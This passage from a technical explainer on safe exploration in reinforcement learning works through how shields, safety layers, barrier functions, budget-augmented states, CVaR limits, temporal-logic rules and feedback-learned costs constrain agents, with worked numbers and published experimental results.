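For the block, overstating L by about 16% shrank the zone from everything to almost nothing, probably because the block's positions and speeds were whole numbers. A limit of 2.00 allows a possible result exactly two units away, but a limit of 1.90 does not, so at 2.00 the agent could rule out very little. The drop might be less abrupt on a finer grid. The pendulum's missing half may be impossible to explore safely from its starting knowledge, or SEE may have missed some of it. Finding the best model is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a simpler test that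 can leave some impossible results in the model.

The absence of violations is limited evidence that the method is safe, because Yang and colleagues built each initial model around the true environment, which guaranteed that the model contained it. They also assume that the agent can start from any state, so, unlike a rover, it doesn't have to travel to collect data. The method goes through every state-action pair, and its computation can grow with the cube of the number of pairs, so they suggest neural networks for larger problems.

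In practice, L is usually not known exactly. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, but never below the true value. The agent can't tell when the value has dropped too low, because its data come only from inside the zone, and the results of actions may change faster outside it. If L is too low, the model can exclude the result that will actually happen, and the agent may take a fatal action it has certified as safe.

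## What changes when each action is checked before it is taken?

A designer can also state a strict safety constraint as a set of permitted actions for each state. A separate component then checks each action the agent proposes and allows it only if it is in the set, whereas the agents in the previous section planned their own routes through states certified as safe. The learning algorithm doesn't have to account for safety, so most standard algorithms will work. But the designer has to supply the check, and every state the agent can reach must have at least one permitted action.

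*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) guarantees this by requiring that every state that could follow a permitted action is safe and has a permitted action of its own. Yang and colleagues' feasible zone uses the same condition. The check must reject every dangerous action, though it may also reject harmless ones.

### Shields: a rule and a model

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed computing such a check, called a shield, before training starts. This requires a rule in formal logic and a model of the parts of the environment that the rule depends on.

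Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of charge per move and must never run out of power away from its charger. The computation first removes the states where the robot is away from the charger with no charge. It then removes every state from which all actions lead to removed states, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. In the remaining states, the robot has enough charge to return to the charger. If it is 3 cells away with 5 units, it may move one cell further, because it would still have the 4 units it needs to return. With only 4 units it may not, because it would run out one cell short of the charger on the way back. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow this move, because the robot would still have 3 units after making it.

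The model leaves out parcels and rewards, so it can be much simpler than the environment, but it must cover everything that could affect safety. If the designer believes that a move might use 2 units of charge, the shield has to assume that it will. A robot that starts with 10 units and actually uses one per move may then travel only 3 cells from the charger instead of 5. A delivery point 4 cells away is safe to visit, but a robot with a fixed shield never gets there, however long it trains.

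Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and a shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none on the list is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random. The computation is feasible only for small numbers of discrete states. A related method for continuous states, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. With 100 values per variable, four variables give 100 million combinations and six give a trillion.

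### Safety layers: the smallest correction

Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a check for continuous actions, such as motor forces, also in 2018. Their safety layer predicts the cost at the next step with a formula that is linear in the action:

predicted cost = c + g · a

Here c is the current cost, a is the action as a list of numbers, and g states how strongly each number affects the cost. A neural network learns g from data collected beforehand. If the prediction exceeds the limit d, the layer makes the smallest change that brings it back to d:

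a(safe) = a − g × (c + g · a − d) / (g · g)

For example, let c = 0.5, d = 0.8 and g = (0.3, 0.4), and suppose the agent proposes (1, 1). The predicted cost is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is 0.4 above the limit. Since g · g = 0.25, the layer subtracts 1.6 × g and executes (0.52, 0.36), whose predicted cost is exactly 0.8. The second component changes more because it affects the predicted cost more.

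*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) lists linear cost functions as this method's assumption. Where the true cost curves upwards, the corrected action's cost can still exceed the limit. The layer also predicts cost only one step ahead. If a car needs three steps to brake, the predicted cost may not exceed the limit until no single action can prevent a collision.

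### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the edge

A control barrier function starts to restrict the agent earlier. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The next state must then satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state)

The number η, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that the agent may use up in one step.

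Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and η = 0.25. After the next step, h must be at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the robot may advance at most 0.5 metres. If it proposes 0.8, the check reduces this to 0.5. On the following step it may advance only 0.375 metres. If its wheels might slip another 0.1 metres forward, the limit on the first step drops to 0.4. With η = 1, the robot could reach the wall in one step, whereas with η = 0.25 it can get arbitrarily close but never touch the wall, and after ten steps it is still at least 11 centimetres away.

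Distance is good enough as h for a robot that can stop immediately. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so its h must be the distance minus the braking distance. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a suitable h is hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

Richard Cheng and colleagues combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning in 2019. Their method starts from an approximate model in which the action affects the next state linearly, and uses a Gaussian process to learn how the real system differs from that model. Zhao and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee holds only if the known model has the right form and the Gaussian process does not understate its uncertainty. They list the method as safe after convergence, but Krasowski and colleagues list it as provably safe during training, assuming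 the unknown disturbances are bounded.

### Recovery zones: learning the check itself

In 2021, Brijesh Thananjeyan and colleagues proposed Recovery RL, which uses earlier data that include violations to train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. Actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold form the recovery zone. When the agent proposes one, a second policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead. The method needs neither a formal model nor a barrier function.

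The critic discounts later violations, so the recovery policy can take over too late. With a discount factor of 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen in six steps has a risk of 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, and one that is certain to happen in five has a risk of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over only when the crash is five steps away, which is too late if it needs six steps to prevent it. A higher discount factor or a lower threshold would make it take over sooner but would also block more actions that are harmless.

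A learned recovery policy can fail, unlike a backup policy that the designer knows to be safe. The critic can also be wrong, particularly about dangers missing from the data. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of conservative safety critics, a related method that draws new actions from the policy until a learned critic accepts one. That critic is designed to overestimate danger, but its errors still weaken the guarantee.

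### MASE and its emergency stop

MASE, the 2023 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, is pessimistic about unfamiliar costs, like DOPE, but it checks single actions instead of whole policies. It permits an action only if the estimated cost μ plus a margin of error Γ is at most the current limit. With a limit of 0.5, a car might have these options:

| Action | Estimated cost | Margin of error | Sum | Permitted |
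|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | No |
| Accelerate | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | No |

Turning left has the lowest estimated cost, but the estimate is too uncertain for the agent to be allowed to try it. If data from similar situations reduce the margin from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent may try it. The set of permitted actions can therefore grow during training, unlike that of a fixed shield.

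If the agent reaches a state where no action passes the check, MASE ends the episode with an emergency stop before any violation occurs. It then penalises the action that led there by c / Γ, where c is a constant and Γ is the smallest margin of error among the actions in the new state. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 if that margin is 0.5, and 20 if it is 0.05. Early in training, many stops are unnecessary, so the penalties are small. MASE recalculates the penalties in its stored data as the margins shrink.

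With this formula, the agent might learn to avoid a new state that has a safe action. If the agent knows precisely that one action in that state is dangerous but knows very little about another, the small margin for the first produces a large penalty, even though the second may be safe.

MASE's strongest assumption is its emergency stop, which must return the agent from any state to the starting state with certainty. Halting a rover inside a crater, for example, would not meet this assumption. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural in safety-critical applications, where human help is usually preferable to violating the safety constraint. They acknowledge that human intervention may be too expensive in hazardous environments. The agent would then have to learn its own way back to the start, which they leave to future work.

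Wendl and colleagues' earlier objection was that it is restrictive to assume such a stop is available in every state. This problem is more basic than expense, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. SOOPER relies on its backup policy instead.

### How a check redirects exploration

The agent can still explore permitted actions as freely as an unconstrained agent. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of handling forbidden actions. Replacement executes a permitted action instead, either a random one or a fixed fail-safe action. Projection executes the permitted action nearest to the one proposed, as safety layers and barrier functions do. Masking prevents the agent from choosing a forbidden action.

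Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the permitted range is −0.6 to 0.6, and the fail-safe action is 0. The table shows what happens to an agent that chooses evenly across the whole range and to one that always proposes 0.9:

| Method | Even choice from −1 to 1 | Always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Even spread from −0.6 to 0.6 | Even spread from −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Fail-safe replacement | 0 in 40% of steps, otherwise an even spread | 0 |
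| Projection | −0.6 in 20% of steps, 0.6 in 20%, otherwise an even spread | 0.6 |
| Masking by rescaling | Even spread from −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.54 |

Random replacement produces the most exploration when the agent's proposals are bad, because each unsafe proposal is replaced with a random safe action. Projection collects much of its data at the edge of the permitted set. This can make the next step harder, since an action at the edge often leads to a state where few actions are safe. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues saw the permitted set shrink quickly after a few unsafe proposals in a row. Masking preserves the agent's pattern of exploration. With discrete actions, it removes the forbidden ones and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For continuous actions, the rescaling version requires the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so the designer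 may have to exclude some safe actions.

None of these methods collects data about forbidden actions. An unconstrained agent may therefore learn more about how its environment behaves, but it also wastes time on actions that a safe policy will never take. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that earlier studies found that checking actions during training reduced the data needed and occasionally led to a better final policy.

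*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn an optimal constrained policy while a filter keeps it inside a safe set and the learning algorithm handles only the task. This contradicts the common belief that a check must limit how well the agent can eventually perform. The designer must already have a filter that is guaranteed to keep the agent inside the safe set. The proof does not apply when the filter forbids something that the best safe policy needs, as with the delivery robot that may travel only 3 cells.

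### Replacing, projecting and masking in experiments

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a small quadrotor hovering. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances pushed it. They first computed a set of states in which the machine could always stay safe, so all the methods used the same knowledge. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each. None of the agents whose actions were checked violated the constraint.

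The table shows results for quadrotor policies trained with three of the algorithms. Two are versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions, which learn only from data collected by the latest policy. The third, TD3, also reuses older data. Each cell gives the average reward (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps in which the check changed the action. In the rows marked "with penalty", the agent lost reward during training whenever it proposed an unsafe action.

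| Response to an unsafe proposal | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.39; 23% | −0.13; 2% | −0.19; 12% |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28; 10% | −0.11; 0% | −0.21; 13% |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27; 27% | −0.34; 41% | −0.26; 5% |
| Fail-safe replacement with penalty | −0.31; 8% | −0.19; 1% | −0.20; 5% |
| Projection | −0.31; 47% | −0.34; 46% | −0.25; 26% |
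| Projection with penalty | −0.33; 44% | −0.24; 2% | −0.22; 26% |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| No check | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |

Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it as simple and effective. However, the table shows that the ranking depends on the algorithm. Masking was the best method for TD3 but the worst of the checks for continuous PPO. The standard deviations for PPO are mostly around 0.1, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a test on energy management in which fail-safe replacement did better than random replacement.

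Without a check, continuous PPO and TD3 violated the constraint in about 95% of steps even after training, and they earned very little reward. Safety and performance did not conflict in this task, because a quadrotor that leaves the safe region also fails to hover. Discrete PPO learned to hover without violations even when its actions were not checked, but the unchecked agents had violated the constraint during training.

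The penalty increased the reward in six of the nine comparisons. It also made unsafe proposals rarer in all six PPO comparisons, but in none of the TD3 ones. The designer has to choose the penalty's size, as with the fine for collisions in the driving example. A mistake matters less here because the check prevents the violation anyway, but if the penalty is too large, the agent may stay unnecessarily far from the edge of the permitted set. *Safety Filtering While Training* lists several kinds of penalty, including a constant one and one proportional to the correction. With a limit of 0.6, a constant penalty is the same for proposals of 0.61 and 0.99. A proportional penalty is 39 times larger for 0.99, so the agent can learn from it which way to move.

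### Coming to rely on the check

An agent whose actions are checked can learn that unsafe proposals are harmless. Suppose the robot near the wall proposes full speed, the check reduces it to a crawl, and the robot earns a reward of 5. If the learning algorithm records that full speed earned 5, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* notes that studies of control systems have found that a policy unaware of the filter repeatedly attempts unsafe actions. In the quadrotor experiment, discrete PPO with projection and no penalty still needed correction in 46% of steps after training, compared with 2% when a penalty was added.

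One remedy is to record the action that the agent took. The robot would then learn that crawling earned 5. This suits algorithms such as TD3 that can learn from another policy's actions. With random replacement, TD3's share of corrected steps fell from 12% to 7%. But PPO's share rose from 23% to 86% with continuous actions and from 2% to 82% with discrete ones. PPO's updates assume that the recorded actions came from its own policy, but most of them came from the check. The records also contained no unsafe proposals, so nothing discouraged the agent from making more.

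An agent can come to rely on the check to correct its actions. If the check stays in place after training, as planned in *Safety Filtering While Training*, frequent corrections affect only performance. Some other methods phase the check out during training, and a policy that still proposes unsafe actions would then take them.

### Guardian: applying the check to the agent's estimates

Checking only the agent's actions can leave errors in its value estimates, its predictions of how much reward will follow each action. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the set of permitted actions to these estimates as well. The method learns first from recorded data, then in the environment. It needs an externally supplied rule that classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe, and each state must have at least one safe action.

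The learner proposes an action, and the guardian executes the nearest permitted one. The learner also updates its value estimates by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has a permitted action worth 6 and a forbidden one that the learner estimates at 20. An ordinary update that assumes the best next action gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Since the agent can never take the forbidden action, experience will not correct the 20, and the error spreads to earlier states. The guarded update considers only permitted actions and gives 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Cai and colleagues prove that repeated guarded updates converge for a finite number of states and a fixed rule, but their proof uses the value of the best permitted action, whereas their algorithm uses an average over the permitted actions.

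They tested the method on Atari video games with only 100,000 steps of play per game. In six games, they also removed parts of it (higher scores are better):

| Game | Full method | Without guarded updates | Without the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 286 | 193 | 172 |
| Breakout | 562 | 416 | 434 |
| Crazy Climber | 124,632 | 108,962 | 102,264 |
| Freeway | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| James Bond | 1,276 | 932 | 862 |
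| Q*bert | 17,464 | 13,478 | 13,867 |

When the guardian still checked actions but the updates were unguarded, at least 70% of its benefit disappeared. In another test, on three games, an agent with a check but ordinary updates stayed about as safe as the full method, but its score collapsed partway through training. These results are good evidence for guarding the updates in this setting, where the recorded data and the agent's own experience differ. However, in a separate comparison on five games, an agent whose check applied only to its actions beat an unchecked agent's score in every game, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

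The evidence about safety is weaker. Cai and colleagues don't state which rule they enforced in each game, so what counted as a violation is unclear. In the Atari game Seaquest, they report a median of 9,634 steps before the first violation, compared with 4,156 for the next-best method. If the guardian had blocked every violation, there would have been none to time, so either the test ran without the guardian or the rule did not cover everything they counted. "Nearest" is also hard to interpret in Atari games, where the actions are separate joystick moves. Krasowski and colleagues had warned that discrete actions may have no meaningful distance between them.

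The guardian may not end the learner's reliance on the check either, because the learner still improves its policy by looking for high estimated values among all actions, including forbidden ones. If it overestimates a forbidden action's value, it can keep proposing that action, and the guardian has to keep replacing it.

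## What may an agent try when each trajectory is judged as a whole?

Most of the checks described so far depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A constraint on the whole trajectory also depends on what happened earlier in the episode, so it can permit an action in one episode and forbid the same action in the same state in another.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, give the example of a robot with two safe routes that cross in the middle of a hazardous area. Suppose the robot may spend at most 10 seconds in the area per trajectory. One route takes 8 seconds to reach the crossing and 2 to leave, and the other takes 2 seconds to reach it and 8 to leave. Each route takes exactly 10 seconds, but a robot that enters by the slow half of the first and leaves by the slow half of the second takes 16. A policy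 based only on the robot's position has to choose the 2-second exit every time, even when the other exit earns more and the robot has enough time left to take it.

### Spending a budget within one episode

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by adding the remaining budget to the agent's state ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). The agent earns the ordinary reward until its remaining budget falls below zero, after which it receives a fixed penalty at every step instead. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so designers can use almost any standard learning algorithm without changing it.

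Suppose the budget is 3 and crossing a patch of mud uses 2. The robot may cross one patch, but with 1 left it may not cross another. If the first patch it meets leads to a reward of 2 and a later one to a reward of 5, a well-trained robot saves its budget for the later one. It can also learn to avoid dead ends. If the only way out of a valley uses 2, entering the valley with 1 left leads to the penalty, and during training the robot gradually lowers its estimate of the value of entering with that budget.

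Sauté doesn't keep the agent safe during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. The agent has to exceed its safety budget to learn what happens when it does. It also learns nothing about the rewards beyond that point, because every step there brings the same penalty. If the agent can't reach a place without exceeding the budget, it can go there during training and still never learn what reward that place offers.

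The proof that the method respects the budget with certainty assumes an infinite penalty, but any real implementation uses a finite one. Suppose a shortcut near the end of an episode earns 5 extra reward but has a 1% chance of overspending, which brings a penalty of 200. The expected penalty is only 2, so the agent takes the shortcut. A penalty above 500 would deter it, but any finite penalty leaves some smaller risk worth taking. Very large penalties can also reduce reward. On a double-pendulum balancing task, average reward rose from 79 to 84 as the penalty went from 100 to 1,000, then fell to 76 at 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical difficulties in training.

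Sauté was first tested on swinging up a single pendulum with a budget of 30. It was combined with three standard algorithms, and each version was trained five times, with 100 test episodes per trained policy. All the Sauté versions stayed within the budget, while the methods that limit only expected cost exceeded it in some episodes. This is good evidence, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim of safety with "probability one", because 500 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6%.

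On the double pendulum, the expected-cost methods satisfied their constraint by pursuing reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Averaging over episodes also averages over starting positions, so a policy can be consistently unsafe from one position and still comply. Sauté applies the same budget to every starting position.

Another test on the double pendulum removed the remaining budget from the agent's state but kept the penalty. The agent became overcautious and left part of its budget unused, which lowered its reward. The same change did little harm on the single pendulum. Those episodes all began in nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by the same point in each episode and could do without the missing information.

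Because the budget is the starting value of one part of the state, a designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did reasonably well with 40 or 80, though some episodes exceeded the budget. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably.

### Why Simmer starts with a smaller budget

Within an episode, a budget gives the agent the most freedom at the start. Across training, the second paper by Sootla and colleagues recommends the opposite order. Their method, Simmer, starts with a small budget and gradually raises it to the real one, because training in their experiments usually began with a burst of high costs, and the burst was smaller when the budget was lower. They suspect that the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and that a strict budget makes it learn this at a lower cost.

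A fixed schedule would keep raising the budget even if the agent were doing badly, so PI Simmer and Q Simmer adjust the budget in response to the agent's costs. PI Simmer uses a standard method from control engineering. It measures the gap between the cost and the scheduled budget, then changes the budget according to the latest gap and the sum of recent gaps. Q Simmer is a small learning algorithm that chooses whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. Its reward is highest when it raises the budget while costs are well below it, or lowers the budget while costs are well above it. On the pendulum, with a budget that had to hold in every episode, both methods produced far fewer violations than a constant budget. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it needs a schedule in advance.

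Simmer was also tested on six Safety Gym tasks with a limit on expected cost. Its budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and it was compared with the same learner using a budget of 25 throughout. Simmer reduced the average cost over training by 22% to 30%. But if the four budgets applied for equally long, their average was 17.5, which is 30% less than 25. The lower budgets alone would be expected to produce about this reduction, so it is not evidence that the agent kept to its current budget more reliably. Final rewards were similar in four tasks, lower in one (24.0 instead of 27.5) and higher in another (8.0 instead of 6.7).

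Simmer also needs more data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. It shrinks the initial burst of violations but doesn't eliminate it, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

### Limits on the worst episodes

A designer who can tolerate some episodes over the cost limit may instead constrain CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. Suppose that out of 100 typical episodes, 90 cost 1, eight cost 5 and two cost 40. The average is 2.1, but the worst ten average (8 × 5 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 12. With a limit of 10, the policy satisfies an expected-cost constraint but violates a CVaR constraint on the worst 10% of episodes.

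Cutting the cost of the 90 ordinary episodes to zero would lower the average to 1.2 but leave the CVaR at 12. Raising their cost to 5 each would also leave the CVaR at 12. A CVaR constraint therefore leaves the agent a lot of freedom to try moderately costly behaviour, as long as those episodes stay out of the worst tenth. To comply, the agent has to lower the total cost of the worst ten episodes. It could cut the cost of one of the two disasters to 5, which would lower the CVaR to 8.5, or cut the eight episodes that cost 5 to 1 each, which would lower it to 8.8.

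Learning algorithms usually work with an equivalent formula:

CVaR = ν + E[ max(0, C − ν) ] / q

Here C is the cost of an episode, q is the fraction of worst episodes (0.1 in the example), and ν is the cost that separates those episodes from the rest. With ν = 5, only the two disasters count, and the formula gives 5 + (0.02 × 35) / 0.1 = 12. In 2017, Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this formula in a Lagrangian method and gave the agent a running record of ν minus the cost so far. Later work extended CVaR constraints to newer algorithms. For example, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC, 2021) builds on an algorithm that reuses old data.

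The running record matters because the same action can have a very different effect on the constraint depending on what the agent has already spent. The table shows this for an action that costs 2, with a limit of 10 for the fixed budget and the chance constraint, and ν = 5 for CVaR:

| Already spent | Sauté budget | Chance constraint on total cost | CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Within budget | No effect | No effect |
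| 9 | Triggers the penalty | Makes the episode a violation | Adds 20 to the weighted cost |
| 11 | No further effect | No further effect | Adds 20 to the weighted cost |

The last row shows an advantage of CVaR, which is the only constraint here that gives an agent a reason to limit the damage after it has exceeded the limit. Under a chance constraint, once the agent is over the limit, going further over makes no difference in that episode, as with the vehicle that had already entered the restricted area. Sauté has the same weakness because its penalty doesn't depend on how far over the limit the agent is.

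### Why rare bad episodes are hard to learn from

The drawback of CVaR is that the estimate depends on very few episodes. Suppose the learner from the example measures its policy in batches of 50 episodes. The average batch contains one disaster, but many contain none or two. The table assumes that four other episodes in each batch cost 5 and the rest cost 1:

| Disasters in the batch | Probability | Measured average | Measured CVaR | Measured share above 10 |
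|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 2.1 | 12 | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.9 | 19 | 4% |

The policy violates a CVaR limit of 10, but in more than a third of batches it appears to have plenty of room for more risk. It complies with a chance constraint that allows at most 3% of episodes to have a cost above 10, but in about a quarter of batches it appears not to. The measured average cost also varies, but much less in absolute terms, so an expected-cost limit with a reasonable margin is easier to enforce.

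Sootla and colleagues included a CVaR learner in two of their tests of Sauté. It limited the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, as an approximation to a budget that must always hold. In one test a robot arm had to reach a target with a budget of 10, and in the other a simple simulated robot had to reach a goal near a hazard with a budget of 20. All four learners in the table build on the same algorithm, TRPO. Each cost cell gives the mean, followed by the level that 99% of episodes did not exceed:

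| Learner | Arm, cost | Robot, cost | Robot, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2; 19.4 | 16.2; 55.1 | 2.89 |
| Expected cost | 6.4; 14.9 | 19.2; 55.1 | 2.96 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 7.8; 17.4 | 0.9; 33.0 | 2.90 |
| Sauté | 4.5; 9.1 | 0.2; 0 | 2.77 |

The worst 1% of the CVaR learner's episodes must have cost at least 17.4 in one test and 33.0 in the other, so it exceeded its limit in both. In the robot task it still removed most of the costly episodes and gave up almost no reward. The expected-cost learner removed none, but its constraint didn't require it to. The unconstrained robot already averaged 16.2, below the budget of 20, even though more than one episode in ten cost around 50. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well expected-cost methods work, but it clearly shows that an expected-cost constraint can allow costly episodes when the average is within budget.

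Sauté wasn't perfect in the robot task either. Sootla and colleagues report that a few episodes exceeded the safety budget. At least 99% of episodes had zero safety cost, so the mean of 0.2 comes from at most 1% of them, which had an average safety cost of about 19 or more.

### Rules about the order of events

Some safety rules concern the order in which things happen. "Never enter the laboratory before washing" doesn't make the laboratory an unsafe state, and no budget expresses it naturally. Designers can write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. Wachi and colleagues consider this approach useful for bringing human knowledge into learning. The washing rule becomes

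(not laboratory) W wash

where W, "weak until", means that the left side must stay true until the right side happens, and forever if it never does.

A program can translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that remembers only what the rule requires. This one has three states. It begins in "unwashed" and changes according to what the agent does:

| Current state | Agent washes | Agent enters the laboratory | Anything else |
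|---|---|---|---|
| Unwashed | Washed | Violated | Unwashed |
| Washed | Washed | Washed | Washed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The agent then explores pairs that combine a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. Suppose a corridor connects a washroom and a laboratory, and the agent washes whenever it enters the washroom. It starts at (corridor, unwashed), where the rule forbids entering the laboratory. It can go to (washroom, washed) and back to the corridor, where it may now enter the laboratory because the pair is (corridor, washed).

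A policy that considers only the agent's location cannot do this. Suppose that in the corridor it chooses the laboratory with probability p and the washroom otherwise. It breaks the rule on its first move in a fraction p of episodes. If p = 0, it never breaks the rule, but the agent never visits the laboratory. With pairs, the agent can choose the washroom first and the laboratory second in every episode.

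Since the rule is known in advance, the agent doesn't have to break it to learn it, whereas a Sauté agent has to exceed its safety budget to learn. The agent does have to know where its actions lead. If the corridor has two unmarked doors, it cannot tell which one it may open. It also needs a reliable way to detect the events in the rule, because if a faulty sensor reported a wash that never happened, an unwashed agent would be allowed into the laboratory.

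Such a rule can make part of the environment permanently unreachable. If the only washroom is on the far side of the laboratory, the agent can never enter either room. Other rules can remove access that the agent already had. "Wash again after every visit to the animal room" adds a transition from "washed" back to "unwashed", so after each visit the agent may not enter the laboratory until it washes again.

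The pairs also give the agent more to learn. It can reuse what it learns about movement, such as how often its wheels slip in the corridor, whether or not it has washed, but it has to learn the value of each action separately for each automaton state. Ten independent rules of this kind have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of "done" and "not done", so a map of 400 squares could have as many as 409,600 pairs.

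A budget is a special case of an automaton constraint. If each step that counts against the budget uses one unit, a budget of 3 corresponds to an automaton with five states, one each for 3, 2, 1 and 0 units left and one for exceeding the budget. Automata can also express requirements that no budget can, such as "eventually return to the charger". But no finite trajectory proves that the agent will never return, so the agent could put off returning indefinitely. A designer who wants to detect violations has to add a deadline.

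### When the label comes at the end

The constraints so far assume that someone can write down the costs or the rule. Often it is easier to watch an episode and say whether it was acceptable. The learner then has to work out which steps made an episode unacceptable.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose a method called RLSF for this problem. An evaluator watches a trajectory, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A segment can be as long as the whole episode. The learner copies the label to every state in the segment and trains a neural network to predict the labels. In the ideal case, its estimate for a state is

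probability of being safe = visits in safe segments / all visits

and it treats the state as unsafe if the result is below one half.

If the labels are correct, these errors can only make safe states look unsafe. An unsafe state makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so it never gets a safe label, while a safe state can get either label. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway in 100 episodes and hits a vase further on in 60 of them. The doorway gets 60 unsafe labels and 40 safe ones, so the learner counts it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels cover every state, a policy within the cost limit under the inferred costs is also within the limit under the true ones.

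The robot now explores less because it has a reason to avoid the doorway and everything behind it. Chirra and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer with more data, but this depends on where the data come from. If the robot keeps behaving the same way, another 1,000 visits will produce about 600 unsafe labels, and the doorway will still be judged unsafe. That judgment changes only if the robot learns to avoid the vase while still using the doorway, but this mistake discourages it from using the doorway at all. Judging shorter segments solves the problem more directly but takes the evaluator more work.

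Long segments fail completely if the agent starts out very unsafe. If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe, more than 99% of 500-step episodes contain an unsafe step, and the learner sees almost no safe labels. For this reason, Chirra and colleagues used labels for single steps in their driving tasks. They did the same in tasks with small obstacles, which the agent touches only briefly. Their results for whole-episode labels come from simpler tasks, in which the permitted cost was zero:

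| Task | Reward with known costs, best run | Reward with labels, average run | Unsafe steps with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 45.3 | 36.4 | 1.90% |
| Car, circle | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.54% |
| Swimmer | 22.6 | 16.1 | 0.01% |
| Half-cheetah | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Hopper | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.29% |
| Walker | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.05% |

The labelled learner earned between 65% and 94% as much reward, and these figures understate its relative performance because they compare its average with a best run. But its violation rates were above zero, so the theoretical guarantee did not fully hold for the neural networks.

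To save labels, RLSF sends the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and worked better than other selection methods that used 2,000. The costs inferred from one robot also transferred to a much more complex four-legged robot, which was about as safe as when trained on the true costs but earned somewhat less reward.

Chirra and colleagues also tried to undo the excess caution by raising the cost limit. In the car task, larger increases led to more reward. But nobody knows how large the error is, and if the increase exceeds it, the policy may no longer be safe. Mistakes by the evaluator can also widen exploration. If the evaluator overlooks an unsafe state in 60 of 100 segments, the learner will count it as safe. Chirra and colleagues didn't test this, because a program generated their labels from the true costs.

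### Learning the limit as well as the costs

RLSF still requires the designer to specify how much cost is acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement. Its learner receives only a label for whether a trajectory, or the first part of one, was still acceptable. If an episode was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened between those steps. The method assumes that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation.

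A neural network reads the trajectory in order and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. With factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.99, the product is 0.38, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. Because the network keeps a summary of earlier steps, the same action can get a factor near 1 early in an episode and a low factor later. RLSF's classifier classifies each state and action without that history.

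The designer sets the share of trajectories that must be acceptable, which is 90% in the experiments. TraCeS takes the negative logarithm of each factor as a cost, which turns the product into a sum that a standard constrained learner can use. The third step above has a cost of 0.92, and the others have costs of about 0.01 or 0.02. The expected total cost must not exceed −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

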